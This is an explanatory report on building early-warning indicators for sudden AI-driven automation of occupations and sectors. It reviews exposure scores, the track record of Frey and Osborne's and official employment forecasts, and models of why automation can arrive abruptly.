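# Building early-warning indicators for sudden automation by AI in a single sector

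## What an early warning of automation has to measure

An early-warning indicator of automation is a measurement that changes before workers in an occupation or sector lose their jobs to artificial intelligence (AI), early enough for them and for governments to respond. The unemployment rate, the best-known labour statistic, rises only after the jobs have gone, too late to serve as a warning. Earlier signs include what AI systems can do, which firms try them and buy them, how much their staff use them, and whether employers still fill vacancies. All of these can change without layoffs following, mainly because AI can take over some of a job's tasks without eliminating the job.

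### Tasks, occupations and sectors

A task is one piece of work within a job, such as answering a billing query. An occupation, such as customer service agent, paralegal or bookkeeper, is a bundle of tasks. A sector is a group of employers in the same line of business, such as insurance or retail. Each sector employs a mix of occupations, some of which are also found in other sectors. Insurers, shops and phone companies all employ customer service agents, and an insurer also employs actuaries, claims adjusters and programmers. Sudden automation of a sector would in practice start with one or two occupations that the sector employs in large numbers.

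Much of the research on automation relies on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks that make them up. Its public website, O*NET OnLine, lists 13 tasks for customer service representatives. These include talking to customers about products and complaints, keeping records of each contact, working out charges, taking payments, issuing refunds, passing unresolved grievances to other departments, checking whether an insurance policy covers a loss, and trying to sell additional services. About 2.8 million people in the United States held this job in 2024.

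Suppose a phone company installs a system that answers routine questions and writes up the record of each call. Even if those two tasks took up most of the agents' day, agents still have to decide, for example, whether to bend the rules for a customer whose refund has gone missing twice. They now take fewer but harder calls. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed attempts to predict automation, gives secretaries and software engineers as examples of occupations that survived even though technology dramatically changed their tasks. It also separates three changes that much of the literature on measuring automation treats as one: a machine may do the whole task, help a worker do it faster, or let a less skilled worker do it. The third could lower agents' pay without reducing their number, and a warning system that counted only jobs would miss it.

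The number of agents the company needs depends on how many hours the work takes and on demand. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 agents spend 60% of their time on tasks that the new system lets them finish in half the time. The same volume of calls now needs the hours of 70 agents. If quicker service brings in 43% more enquiries, the company still needs all 100. If enquiries stay flat, it needs 70, and it can get there without dismissing anybody. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and the company replaces none of them, it reaches 70 in a little over a year and a half. O*NET OnLine shows a projected decline in customer service employment between 2024 and 2034 but also 341,700 projected job openings, because openings arise when people leave as well as when an occupation grows. An employer that wants fewer agents can begin by leaving some of those openings unfilled.

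### From capability to layoffs

The usual path from a new AI capability to lost jobs has six stages. First, AI becomes able to do a task, which researchers can see in tests. A firm tries the AI out, perhaps with one team or product line. The firm then buys it. Staff or customers start to use it routinely. Hiring slows. Finally, the firm lays people off, and they apply for unemployment benefits. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), follows these claims for signs of AI-related job loss.

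Many tasks never get past the first stages, or get past them slowly. *Labor market impacts of AI*, a March 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic, compared what AI could do in each occupation with what people were using it for, a measure called observed exposure. It found that actual use was a fraction of what was feasible. Surveys of firms give widely varying figures. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) reported that about one firm in five used AI or planned to, and that fewer than a third of employees used it within the firms that had it. In Texas, two-thirds of the firms that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas surveyed in May 2026 reported using AI, up from 40% two years earlier, according to Smith (2026), in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. The surveys cover different dates and countries, and their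 questions may differ too. A firm can truthfully report that it uses AI when one manager drafts emails with it, so these figures don't show how far beyond the trial stage a firm has gone.

Denmark provides unusually direct evidence on the step from use to hiring. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and followed them month by month through a register of every wage payment. Adopters are larger than other firms and employ more people in occupations open to AI, so a plain comparison would mislead. The paper instead measured each firm against the employment path it was already on. Adopters fell behind that path by more than non-adopters did, by 6% after two years and by 11% in late 2025. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and was due to reduced hiring, not layoffs. This supports the order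 of the later stages and suggests that a visible shortfall in staff takes years to appear after first use. However, the evidence covers one cohort in one small country, and firms that start with a 2026 system may move faster than firms that started with a 2023 one.

A firm need not go through the stages in order. It can cut staff because it expects AI to replace them, before AI has replaced anyone. It can also cancel a contract with an outside call centre, and the layoffs then happen at a contractor that may never have bought any AI.

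### Leading indicators, lead time and false alarms

A leading indicator changes before the outcome analysts want to predict, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The same indicator can be either, depending on the outcome. A fall in hiring, for example, comes before layoffs but after the purchase of software. For a graduate seeking a first job in a call centre, the fall in hiring is already the harm, so a system built to predict layoffs would give that graduate no warning.

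Lead time is the interval between a usable warning and the job losses it warns of. The Danish firms were already behind their path in 2025, but the paper that showed this came out in September 2026, so a government that waited for it would have had no lead time for that first shortfall. The paper's wage records are monthly, and an office that watched them continuously could have seen the gap much sooner, though it would have had to act on noisier data.

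Earlier signals give more notice but are less reliable. If half of the occupations stall at each of the five steps between the six stages, an occupation where AI has just become capable of the main tasks has a one in 32 chance of ending in layoffs. The chance is one in eight where firms have already bought the systems, and one in two where hiring has already slowed. Nobody knows the true fractions, and they surely differ between occupations, but the chances rise in this order as long as some occupations stall at every step. A monitor who raised the alarm at every new capability would be wrong most of the time, while one who waited for hiring to slow would be right more often but could give far less notice.

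A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen within the stated period. "AI threatens call-centre jobs" can never be a false alarm because it sets no deadline, whereas "employment of customer service agents will fall by 10% within 18 months" can be checked. Declines that later reverse can cause false alarms. The UK government's assessment describes an analysis of British job postings in which advertisements fell further in the occupations most exposed to AI. The effect became statistically significant about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, but after around 20 months postings had returned to their original level. A warning of lasting decline issued when postings were at their lowest would have looked well founded.

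A forecast of job losses in an occupation may also come true in a bad year regardless of AI's effect, because employers cut staff when taxes, interest rates or demand change. Hospitality, a sector with relatively little work that AI can do, accounted for 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025, according to the same assessment. An early warning therefore has to predict displacement, the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does the work, which is harder to observe than a fall in employment.

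### Exposure

The most common measure of the first stage is exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. The standard scale comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which rated O*NET tasks against large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality, 0.5 if this would require software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. The middle score is 0.5 because the added software requires extra investment.

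Eloundou and colleagues score an occupation by taking a weighted average of its task scores. O*NET marks some tasks in each occupation as core and others as supplemental, and core tasks get twice the weight. They multiply each task's score by its weight, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the weights. The table shows this calculation for a customer service job reduced to four tasks. The scores are illustrative, and so is the classification of the last task as supplemental.

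| Task | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records of customer contacts | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Work out charges and collect payments | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Talk to customers by telephone or in person | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Compare disputed goods with the invoice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | | 4 |

The occupation's exposure is 4 divided by 7, or 0.57, when tasks that need added software count as half. It would be 0.29 if those tasks counted for nothing and 0.86 if they counted in full. Eloundou and colleagues report all three versions, and the choice matters just as much across the whole economy. By their human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, and up to 49% have at least half exposed when every kind of added software counts in full. Counting those tasks as half gives 19%.

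These numbers are rough for several reasons. The raters knew language models well but lacked firsthand knowledge of most of the occupations. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, also rated the tasks on the same three-score scale, and its ratings matched the humans' about two-thirds of the time. The average ignores how many hours each task takes, so a worker who spends six hours a day on the telephone and ten minutes on paperwork looks much like one who does the reverse. Barbers got fairly high exposure scores, which the paper itself calls curious. The ratings also date from 2023. The UK government's assessment reports that the length of task AI agents can finish on their own has been doubling about every seven months in fields such as coding, so a task that scored 0 or 0.5 then may deserve a higher score now.

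Exposure scores have larger limits for a warning system, which better rating would not fix. They do not distinguish a tool that helps an agent from a system that replaces one, since both save time. They also do not indicate timing, and Eloundou and colleagues expressly decline to predict when anyone will adopt the technology. A high score marks an occupation as worth watching, but automation could come next year, in fifteen years, or never.

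### The position in late 2026

By late 2026, AI capability and adoption have grown a lot and hiring has weakened for some groups, but layoffs have barely changed. US unemployment was 4% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Anthropic's March report found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026 among recent graduates, who might be the first to suffer.

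The findings are more worrying for people looking for work. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations than in others, especially among the young. Workers in exposed occupations are losing or leaving jobs no faster than before, but they take longer to find new ones. Using US payroll data, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, revised August 2026) reports that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had followed the trend for people of the same age in less exposed work. This is mainly because firms hire fewer young people into the exposed jobs. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) reports a similar drop in permanent hires of young people, while total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly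 from that at other firms.

It is still disputed how much of this was caused by AI. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) breaks down the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which Americans leave unemployment. The rate fell most among workers strongly attached to the labour force in occupations exposed to AI, as one would expect if AI were responsible, but that group accounted for at most about a third of the total fall. About half came from workers whose occupations have little exposure to AI.

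## How accurate past automation forecasts were

Exposure scores for language models date from 2023, so researchers have had only a few years to compare them with what happened to jobs. They have had much longer to check the scores from a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, which estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Other researchers soon applied those scores to Britain, Germany, Japan, Australia and dozens of developing countries. By August 2019 more than 4,100 works had cited the paper, according to *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), one of several studies that have checked such forecasts against employment records.

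### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated what share of US jobs computers could take over with the machine learning and mobile robotics of the time. They started with 702 occupations from O*NET, which covered about 97% of US jobs. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task lists of 70 of these occupations and labelled each one, choosing those whose labels they felt surest of. They labelled an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. Cashiers, paralegals, loan officers, taxi drivers and accountants were labelled 1, while surgeons, lawyers, clergy, waiters and chief executives were labelled 0.

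To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed measurements that exist for every occupation. They used O*NET, which rates occupations on hundreds of abilities, skills and working conditions. They picked nine of these ratings, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, to represent three engineering bottlenecks that they argued still limited what machines could do. The first, perception and manipulation, includes handling irregular objects and working in cluttered places such as private homes. The second, creative intelligence, is the ability to come up with new and valuable ideas. The third, social intelligence, is what people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others.

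A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, then worked out how the nine ratings went together with the 70 labels. For each occupation it computes a score f, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 2 gives 0.88, and an f of −2 gives 0.12. This probability measures how closely an occupation resembles those the experts considered automatable. Many readers mistook it for the chance that the jobs would disappear by a particular date.

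Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7 and low-risk if it was below 0.3. In 2010, the high-risk group had 47% of employment, the medium-risk group 19% and the low-risk group 33%.

The classifier reproduced the experts' labels well. Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. However, this shows only that the labels follow a pattern, so if the experts were wrong about accountants, a classifier that agrees with them is also wrong.

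They may well have been wrong about accountants. Coelli and Borland point out that O*NET's tasks for accountants and auditors include interviewing workers, advising management and designing accounting systems, which makes it seem unlikely that machines could take over the whole occupation. They also found that occupations demanding more dexterity tended to get higher risk scores, the opposite of what a dexterity bottleneck implies. The headline share of jobs at high risk also depends heavily on the cut-off. By their calculation, it is 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with one of 0.9.

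Frey and Osborne were ambiguous about timing. They described the high-risk jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring jobs being automated relatively soon, and foresaw two waves of automation with a plateau between them. But in a section on limitations, they said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would be automated. That would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and technical progress, none of which they had modelled.

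The evidence for the two waves is weak. Frey and Osborne inferred them because most occupations scored close to 0 or 1, with few in between. Coelli and Borland think this pattern is probably an artefact of the method. The formula pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the experts had labelled 37 of the 70 occupations automatable, an almost even split. If so, a monitor could not have relied on the scores to predict when occupations would be automated.

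### What happened to the jobs

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's automation risk scores with employment growth in 701 US occupations from 2013 to 2018. They accepted that Frey and Osborne had not tried to forecast total employment, and tested only whether occupations with higher scores did worse than others. Employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations over the five years and 10.9% in the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. The scores themselves predicted growth somewhat better than the high-risk label did. Growth averaged about 13% for occupations with a score of 0 and about 6% for those with a score of 1, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the scores explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations.

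Coelli and Borland then added a much simpler classification, used by economists since 2003, that sorts jobs as routine or non-routine and as manual or cognitive. Routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1%, while each of the other three groups grew by 11% or 12%. Once the calculation included these four categories, the scores no longer had a detectable relationship with growth. The 702 probabilities would therefore have added little for anyone who already knew that clerical and sales jobs were doing badly.

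Five years is a short time to test a claim about "a decade or two", but some errors were already very large. Frey and Osborne had put personal care aides at high risk of automation, yet the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

The best evidence that risk scores can rank occupations comes from the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), which covers 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. The OECD built its own scores from Frey and Osborne's labels and a survey of individual workers. Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half, and the OECD calls its scores good predictors of growth. But even the riskier half grew, and food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk score, had the second-fastest employment growth. Employment grew no more slowly in countries with more jobs at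 risk, so a high national score would have been no reason to expect mass unemployment.

Both of these studies compare risk scores with employment without checking whether any automation took place. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, examined automation itself, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. Two published vulnerability scores, combined with pay and employment, explained about 15% of the variation in automation, while 25 ordinary job features from O*NET explained about 55%. According to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, a summary of the published version, the strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work, a sign of old-fashioned mechanisation. The best predictors did not change over the twenty years.

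Scholl and Hanson also found that jobs which became more automated did not, on average, lose employment or pay. A warning system could therefore measure automation accurately and still fail to predict job losses. This evidence is too weak to support their suggestion that workers have little to fear from an automation revolution, because an average can hide a few occupations that collapsed and the data end three years before ChatGPT's release.

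Handel's 2022 study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed 27 occupations, such as truck drivers, translators, fast-food workers and paralegals, that widely cited works had named as vulnerable to AI and robots. Between 2008 and 2018, their combined employment grew by 7.5%, slightly faster than the 6.6% for all jobs. Older technology or offshoring had already affected most of the occupations that did badly. Employment of telemarketers fell by 51%, which the agency's researchers attributed mainly to do-not-call registries and caller ID.

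In the same study, only 15% of the 669 US occupations tracked from 1999 to 2018 shrank by at least a quarter per decade, and those occupations held 9% of all jobs at the start. Losing 47% of jobs over twenty years would require roughly that rate of decline across the whole economy.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the newest test. It compares Frey and Osborne's scores with employment from 2019 to 2024, a period that includes the pandemic and the first two years of ChatGPT. It covers 70 occupations, chosen because AI's applicability to them, as measured from records of Microsoft Copilot use, was either especially high or very low. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in medium-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones.

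Those averages count each occupation equally, whatever its size, so a small occupation can skew them. Employment of fashion and other models, a tiny occupation with a risk score of 0.98, grew by 131%. Without it, the high-risk average is about −6%, roughly the same as the medium-risk average, so the scores distinguished only the low-risk group from the other two. They also did little to predict which individual occupations would shrink. Employment fell in 21 of the 36 high-risk occupations, 11 of the 18 medium-risk ones and 8 of the 16 low-risk ones. The pandemic accounts for an unknown part of these changes.

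In these tests, Frey and Osborne's approach was partly successful at ranking jobs. Jobs with low scores generally did better than jobs with high ones, in three different periods and with two sets of scores. But the differences were only some percentage points of growth, when many readers had expected occupations to vanish, and four crude categories did as well as the scores in the one study that tried them. None of the tests found anything in the scores that indicated when an occupation would start to lose jobs.

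### Writing and programming

Frey and Osborne thought highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated in the coming decades, so occupations with high originality ratings ranked as safe. This weakness mattered more as language models improved. Writers and authors scored 3.8%, developers of software applications 4.2%, editors 5.5% and graphic designers 8.2%. Some similar occupations scored much higher. Computer programmers, whom US statistics count separately from software developers, scored 48%, in the middle of the medium group, and technical writers scored 89%.

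The paper gave making a subtle joke as an example of a hard creative task, because a computer would need a store of knowledge comparable to a person's. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as jokes by humans. They also cite a February 2026 news report in which Spotify said that its best developers had not written a line of code since December. AI overcame the bottleneck in text and code within about a decade, while robots still had trouble with much ordinary manual work.

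That was an error about technology, and it is less clear whether it was also an error about jobs. According to Broady and colleagues, the number of writers rose by 4% and the number of editors fell by 1% between 2019 and 2024. The number of US computer programmers fell by 41% between 2008 and 2018, before language models could write useful code, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics study attributes this decline mostly to offshoring. A forecaster who had predicted in 2008 that AI would shrink the occupation would have been right about the decline, but for the wrong reason.

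A warning system's list of occupations to watch goes out of date. An office that fixed its list in 2013 would have put writers and application developers near the bottom, and would have been watching other occupations when ChatGPT came out.

### The defence that it was never a forecast

Frey and Osborne's reply to most of this is that their study "wasn't even a prediction" (Osborne and Frey 2018, *Automation and the future of work*). They had estimated how many existing jobs could technically be automated, without saying how quickly that would happen. They compare their figure with agriculture, which employed over 40% of US workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2%. Someone who had called those farm jobs automatable in 1900 would have been right, even if little changed for years. They also point out that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon correctly predicted in 1960 that routine office jobs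 would decline, without saying when.

The defence accurately describes the limits the 2013 paper states, and it answers the crudest criticism, that half of American jobs still haven't disappeared. It is less convincing about timing, since the paper did offer "a decade or two" and a rough timeline. It also doesn't address the test by Coelli and Borland, who checked only whether the scores helped to explain which jobs grew faster.

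Under this defence, the 47% figure can't serve as a warning, because it is consistent with both slow and rapid job losses. The farm jobs took most of a century to disappear, long enough for farm workers' children to find other occupations. Workers and governments would prepare quite differently for a change that takes three years.

Even as an estimate of potential, the 47% figure depends heavily on method. Two later studies, one by researchers in Mannheim and the other by the OECD, started from the same expert labels but estimated that 9% and 14% of jobs were at high risk. They used data on individual workers, who may do different tasks under the same job title. Osborne and Frey object that the Mannheim study lets a worker's sex, age and education affect the result, so that a taxi driver with a doctorate looks safer from self-driving cars than one without. They also doubt that truck drivers'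 work differs enough to explain the gap between 14% and 47%. These objections are reasonable, but an estimate that can fall from 47% to 9% when researchers make other defensible choices is a poor trigger for public spending.

### Offshoring and the official projections

Frey and Osborne's method built on earlier work on offshoring. The economist Alan Blinder had read the O*NET descriptions of US occupations and given each a score, which he admitted was subjective, for how easily its work could move to another country. He concluded that between 22% and 29% of US jobs were offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. Like Frey and Osborne after him, he declined to estimate how many would actually move. A decade later, Adam Ozimek found that most of the jobs Blinder had marked as vulnerable had kept growing at a healthy rate. Anthropic's March report cites this finding in a passage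 on the poor record of such forecasts.

A forecast of job losses can fail even when the threat behind it is real, as happened in customer service. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics study, companies moved a great deal of call-centre work abroad between 2008 and 2018, yet the number of customer service representatives in the United States rose by 32%. Demand for the work grew faster than companies moved it abroad.

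The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in every US occupation ten years ahead, taking account of population, economic growth and known technologies. For the 27 occupations in Handel's study, it projected employment growth of 7.8% between 2008 and 2018, very close to the actual 7.5%. The match is partly luck, because errors for two groups of occupations offset each other. Employment grew by 13.9% instead of the projected 8.7% in occupations that only the newest AI and robots might affect, and by 2.7% instead of the projected 7.1% in those that earlier computing had already affected.

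The errors were much larger for single occupations. The table compares some of the projections with the actual outcomes and with the simplest forecast, that the next decade will repeat the last one.

| Occupation | Growth 1999–2009 | Official projection 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Journalists | −20% | −6% | −28% |
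| Ticket and reservation agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% |
| Loan officers | +49% | +10% | −4% |
| Personal financial advisors | +87% | +30% | +30% |

Comparable figures exist for 26 of the 27 occupations. Repeating the previous decade's growth would have been more accurate than the official projection in 13 of them and less accurate in the other 13. The median miss was about 11 percentage points for the repeated trend and 13 for the projection. The comparison is rough, because the data for the two periods come from different series and a forecaster in 2008 would not have had the figures for 2009. But the result agrees with a broader study of the government's occupational outlooks by Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic. According to the summary in Anthropic's report, the outlooks generally got the direction right but added little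 to a straight-line extension of past trends.

A warning system exists to catch steep declines, so the errors on those matter more here than the average error. Five of the 26 occupations lost at least a fifth of their jobs. In all five, repeating the earlier trend gave a closer forecast than the official projection, which was for a mild decline or even growth. The official forecasters seem to have assumed that steep declines would level off, but these didn't.

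Extrapolating a past trend has the opposite weakness, because it cannot predict a reversal. It would have predicted that the number of loan officers would grow by half in a decade, when the number in fact fell slightly. More recently, employment of interpreters and translators rose by 49% between 2008 and 2018, when machine translation was already improving quickly, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a further 20% increase by 2029. By 2024 employment was instead 9% below its 2019 level, according to Broady and colleagues, whose data leave out the self-employed. Sudden automation would by definition be a break in the trend, so an indicator is useful if it can detect such breaks.

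### Predictions by AI company leaders

The best-known recent forecasts come from AI executives. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks of white-collar workers, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers, within 12 to 18 months.

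Amodei's prediction is in some ways better than the academic ones because it includes quantities and a deadline. The early end of his range has passed without what he predicted happening, and US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, but the late end is May 2030. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19% shortfall among the youngest workers in exposed occupations, relative to young people in other work. This is in the direction he predicted, but well under half the size.

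Amodei's forecast will still be hard to score. It uses "could" and gives no probability, so it would not strictly be wrong if the job losses didn't happen. No statistical agency counts entry-level white-collar jobs, and different definitions would give different answers. Amodei also repeated the range of one to five years in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Counting from the essay instead of the interview makes the deadline eight months later, and further restatements could delay it again.

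Suleyman's deadline falls between February and August 2027. His forecast is about tasks, so it could come true without any lawyer or accountant losing a job.

Leaders of AI companies see new models before the public does, which helps them predict what AI will be able to do, but not how quickly an insurer or a law firm will reorganise its staff. Radiology illustrates the difference. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that the outlook for radiology jobs over the next five to ten years was quite negative. AI programs later matched radiologists at reading many kinds of image, but the number of US radiologists treating patients rose slightly, from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, the last year in the Bureau of Labor Statistics study. According to the study, reading images is only part of radiologists' work, and an ageing population needs more scans.

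### Rules for an indicator

These failures suggest that indicator designers should set a fixed calendar date for checking each warning, so that the deadline does not move when somebody repeats the forecast.

The forecast also needs a quantity from a named data series, such as the number of telemarketers the Bureau of Labor Statistics would count in 2018. Frey and Osborne's probability of 0.99 for telemarketers measured only how closely the job resembled occupations they had labelled automatable. The forecast should also include a probability for the predicted outcome, because without one a single hit or miss proves nothing.

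Finally, the indicator has to be more accurate than a naive baseline, a forecast anyone could make without it. The obvious baseline is a repeat of the recent trend. Coelli and Borland's result suggests a second, the average growth of similar jobs, such as all routine office work. Suppose, with invented figures, that paralegal employment fell by 2% over the past two years, and that an indicator forecasts a fall of 12% over the next two. If employment then falls by 9%, the indicator missed by 3 points and the repeated trend by 7, so the indicator was worth having. If it falls by 4%, the indicator missed by 8 points and the trend by 2, even though the indicator correctly forecast that the decline would speed up.

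The result for one occupation is weak evidence of an indicator's accuracy, so the comparison has to cover every occupation on the watch list, including those for which the indicator forecast no change. For rare events such as steep declines, the baseline is the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the occupations watched. In the two decades before 2018, about 15% of US occupations shrank by a quarter or more per decade. Predicting a decline of that size for randomly chosen occupations would have been right about one time in seven, and an indicator that does no better is no help in identifying which jobs are at risk.

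## Deciding what to warn of, for whom and how early

Before choosing indicators, designers of a warning system have to define the event they want to predict. One workable definition is that employment in an occupation falls at least 15% below its trend within 12 months. Changing any part of this definition, such as the 15% threshold or the 12-month window, would change which occupations meet it.

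### Defining the event

Measuring employment against its trend separates a sudden break from a decline that is already visible. Suppose an occupation has 200,000 workers and has been growing by 2% a year. Its trend for next year is 204,000, so the event occurs if employment drops more than 15% below that, to under 173,400. If the occupation has been shrinking by 8% a year, the trend is 184,000 and the threshold is 156,400. The monitor should fix the trend on the day of the warning, because recalculating it each month would lower it as employment fell and make the gap look smaller.

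The size of the fall and the length of the window determine what counts as sudden. Even the collapse of US telemarketing in the decade to 2018 averaged only about 7% a year, so it might never have met the 15% test in any year. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) studied workers whose occupations shrank by at least a quarter over roughly three decades, or about 1% a year. That rate suits research on whole careers but is far too slow for an alarm. A monitor could watch for a slower event alongside the fast one, such as employment 25% below trend within three years.

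Because a recession can push most occupations below trend at once, the definition can also require the occupation to do clearly worse than similar occupations in which AI can do little of the work. It should require the fall to last, too. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), which classifies the ways AI changes jobs, includes cases in which firms undo automation because quality or reliability turned out too low. Requiring employment to stay below the threshold for, say, six months would exclude cases in which firms soon rehire. Forecasters would have to wait longer to learn whether a warning was right, but they could still issue it just as early.

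Employers also reorganize work into different jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans describes a hospital where AI starts to read the radiologists' images. The hospital might split the remaining work between a clinician who advises other doctors and a specialist who monitors the AI. Official statistics could then show fewer radiologists even if everyone still works there, so anyone tracking the occupation has to check whether related ones grew as it shrank.

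An occupation is usually a better unit to monitor than a sector, because a sector's total can obscure job losses in one occupation. If customer service agents are 15% of the staff in insurance and a third of them lose their jobs, employment in insurance falls by only 5%. National figures for an occupation can obscure local losses in the same way. Losing 1,000 call-centre jobs is a crisis for a town with 10,000 workers, but it barely changes the total for an occupation of 2.8 million people. National occupation figures are a sensible default, with regional breakdowns for places that depend heavily on one kind of work.

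### Why automation can come suddenly

AI systems can improve gradually without employment falling gradually. In many jobs, the result is worthless unless several steps all go right. Economists call this O-ring production, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI.

Suppose an AI system processes insurance claims in ten steps, and an error at any step spoils the claim. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the system processes about 60% of claims correctly (0.95^10). Raising each step's success rate to 99% increases that to about 90%, which cuts failures from about 40 in every 100 claims to about 10.

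| Success rate per step | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) applies the same formula to whole jobs. If AI can do a share β of all tasks, and a job has τ core tasks drawn at random from them, the chance that AI can do the entire job is β^τ. A job with two core tasks is at risk early, while one with twenty looks safe for a long time and then becomes automatable over a narrow range of β. The formula assumes that failures are independent, but an AI system that fails at one step may well fail at related ones. Its errors then fall in fewer claims, and more claims succeed than the table implies.

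A firm can switch to AI abruptly even when the AI's reliability improves gradually. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can hand AI a chain of consecutive steps and have a person check only the final output. In an invented example, a worker needs 100 minutes to do ten steps by hand and 40 minutes to check the AI's finished work, and the AI starts again whenever the check fails. If each step is 90% reliable, the worker spends an average of 115 minutes on checks before one passes, so the firm keeps doing the work by hand. The average falls to 67 minutes at 95% reliability and 44 minutes at 99%. The firm switches at about 91%. Improvements below that level save it no labour, but going from 91% to 95% cuts the worker's time by a third.

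Demirer and colleagues find some support for chaining in records of how people use AI. The steps AI does in a workflow tend to be adjacent, and AI is more likely to do a similar step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. When the steps suited to AI are scattered, AI does fewer of them. But these comparisons between workflows don't show firms crossing a threshold together.

Gans and Goldfarb's model also implies that workers may do well until shortly before they lose their jobs. When AI takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others. Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the value of the job is all ten qualities multiplied together. If AI takes one task, each of the other nine gets 67 minutes and improves by 11%. Together, these improvements multiply the job's value by 2.6, so the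 firm gains even if the AI does its own task only 40% as well as the worker did. Real work rarely improves in strict proportion to time, so the size of this effect is doubtful, but the direction is plausible.

The incentive to automate changes when only one task is left. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a newsletter post by aleximas about the model, points out that a firm that automates one of twenty remaining tasks still has to pay a worker, while automating the last one saves the entire wage. A firm might therefore spend $10 million to automate the last task even if it would never spend that much on one of the twenty. This means that a monitor can't take rising wages and hiring in an exposed occupation as proof of safety.

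Prices can also create a threshold. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* distinguishes automation that happens because AI has become cheap enough from automation that happens because it has become capable enough. Suppose a human agent costs $6 per enquiry and an equally good AI system costs $16, with the AI's price halving every year. The AI would cost $8 after one year and $4 after two, so firms would have no reason to switch for more than a year, but a strong reason by the end of the second. Many firms buy from the same few AI suppliers, so a price cut reaches them at the same time, although differences in wages and set-up costs would spread out their decisions. Some work may never reach that threshold. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports the argument that most jobs aren't worth the trouble of automating, even for a very capable AI.

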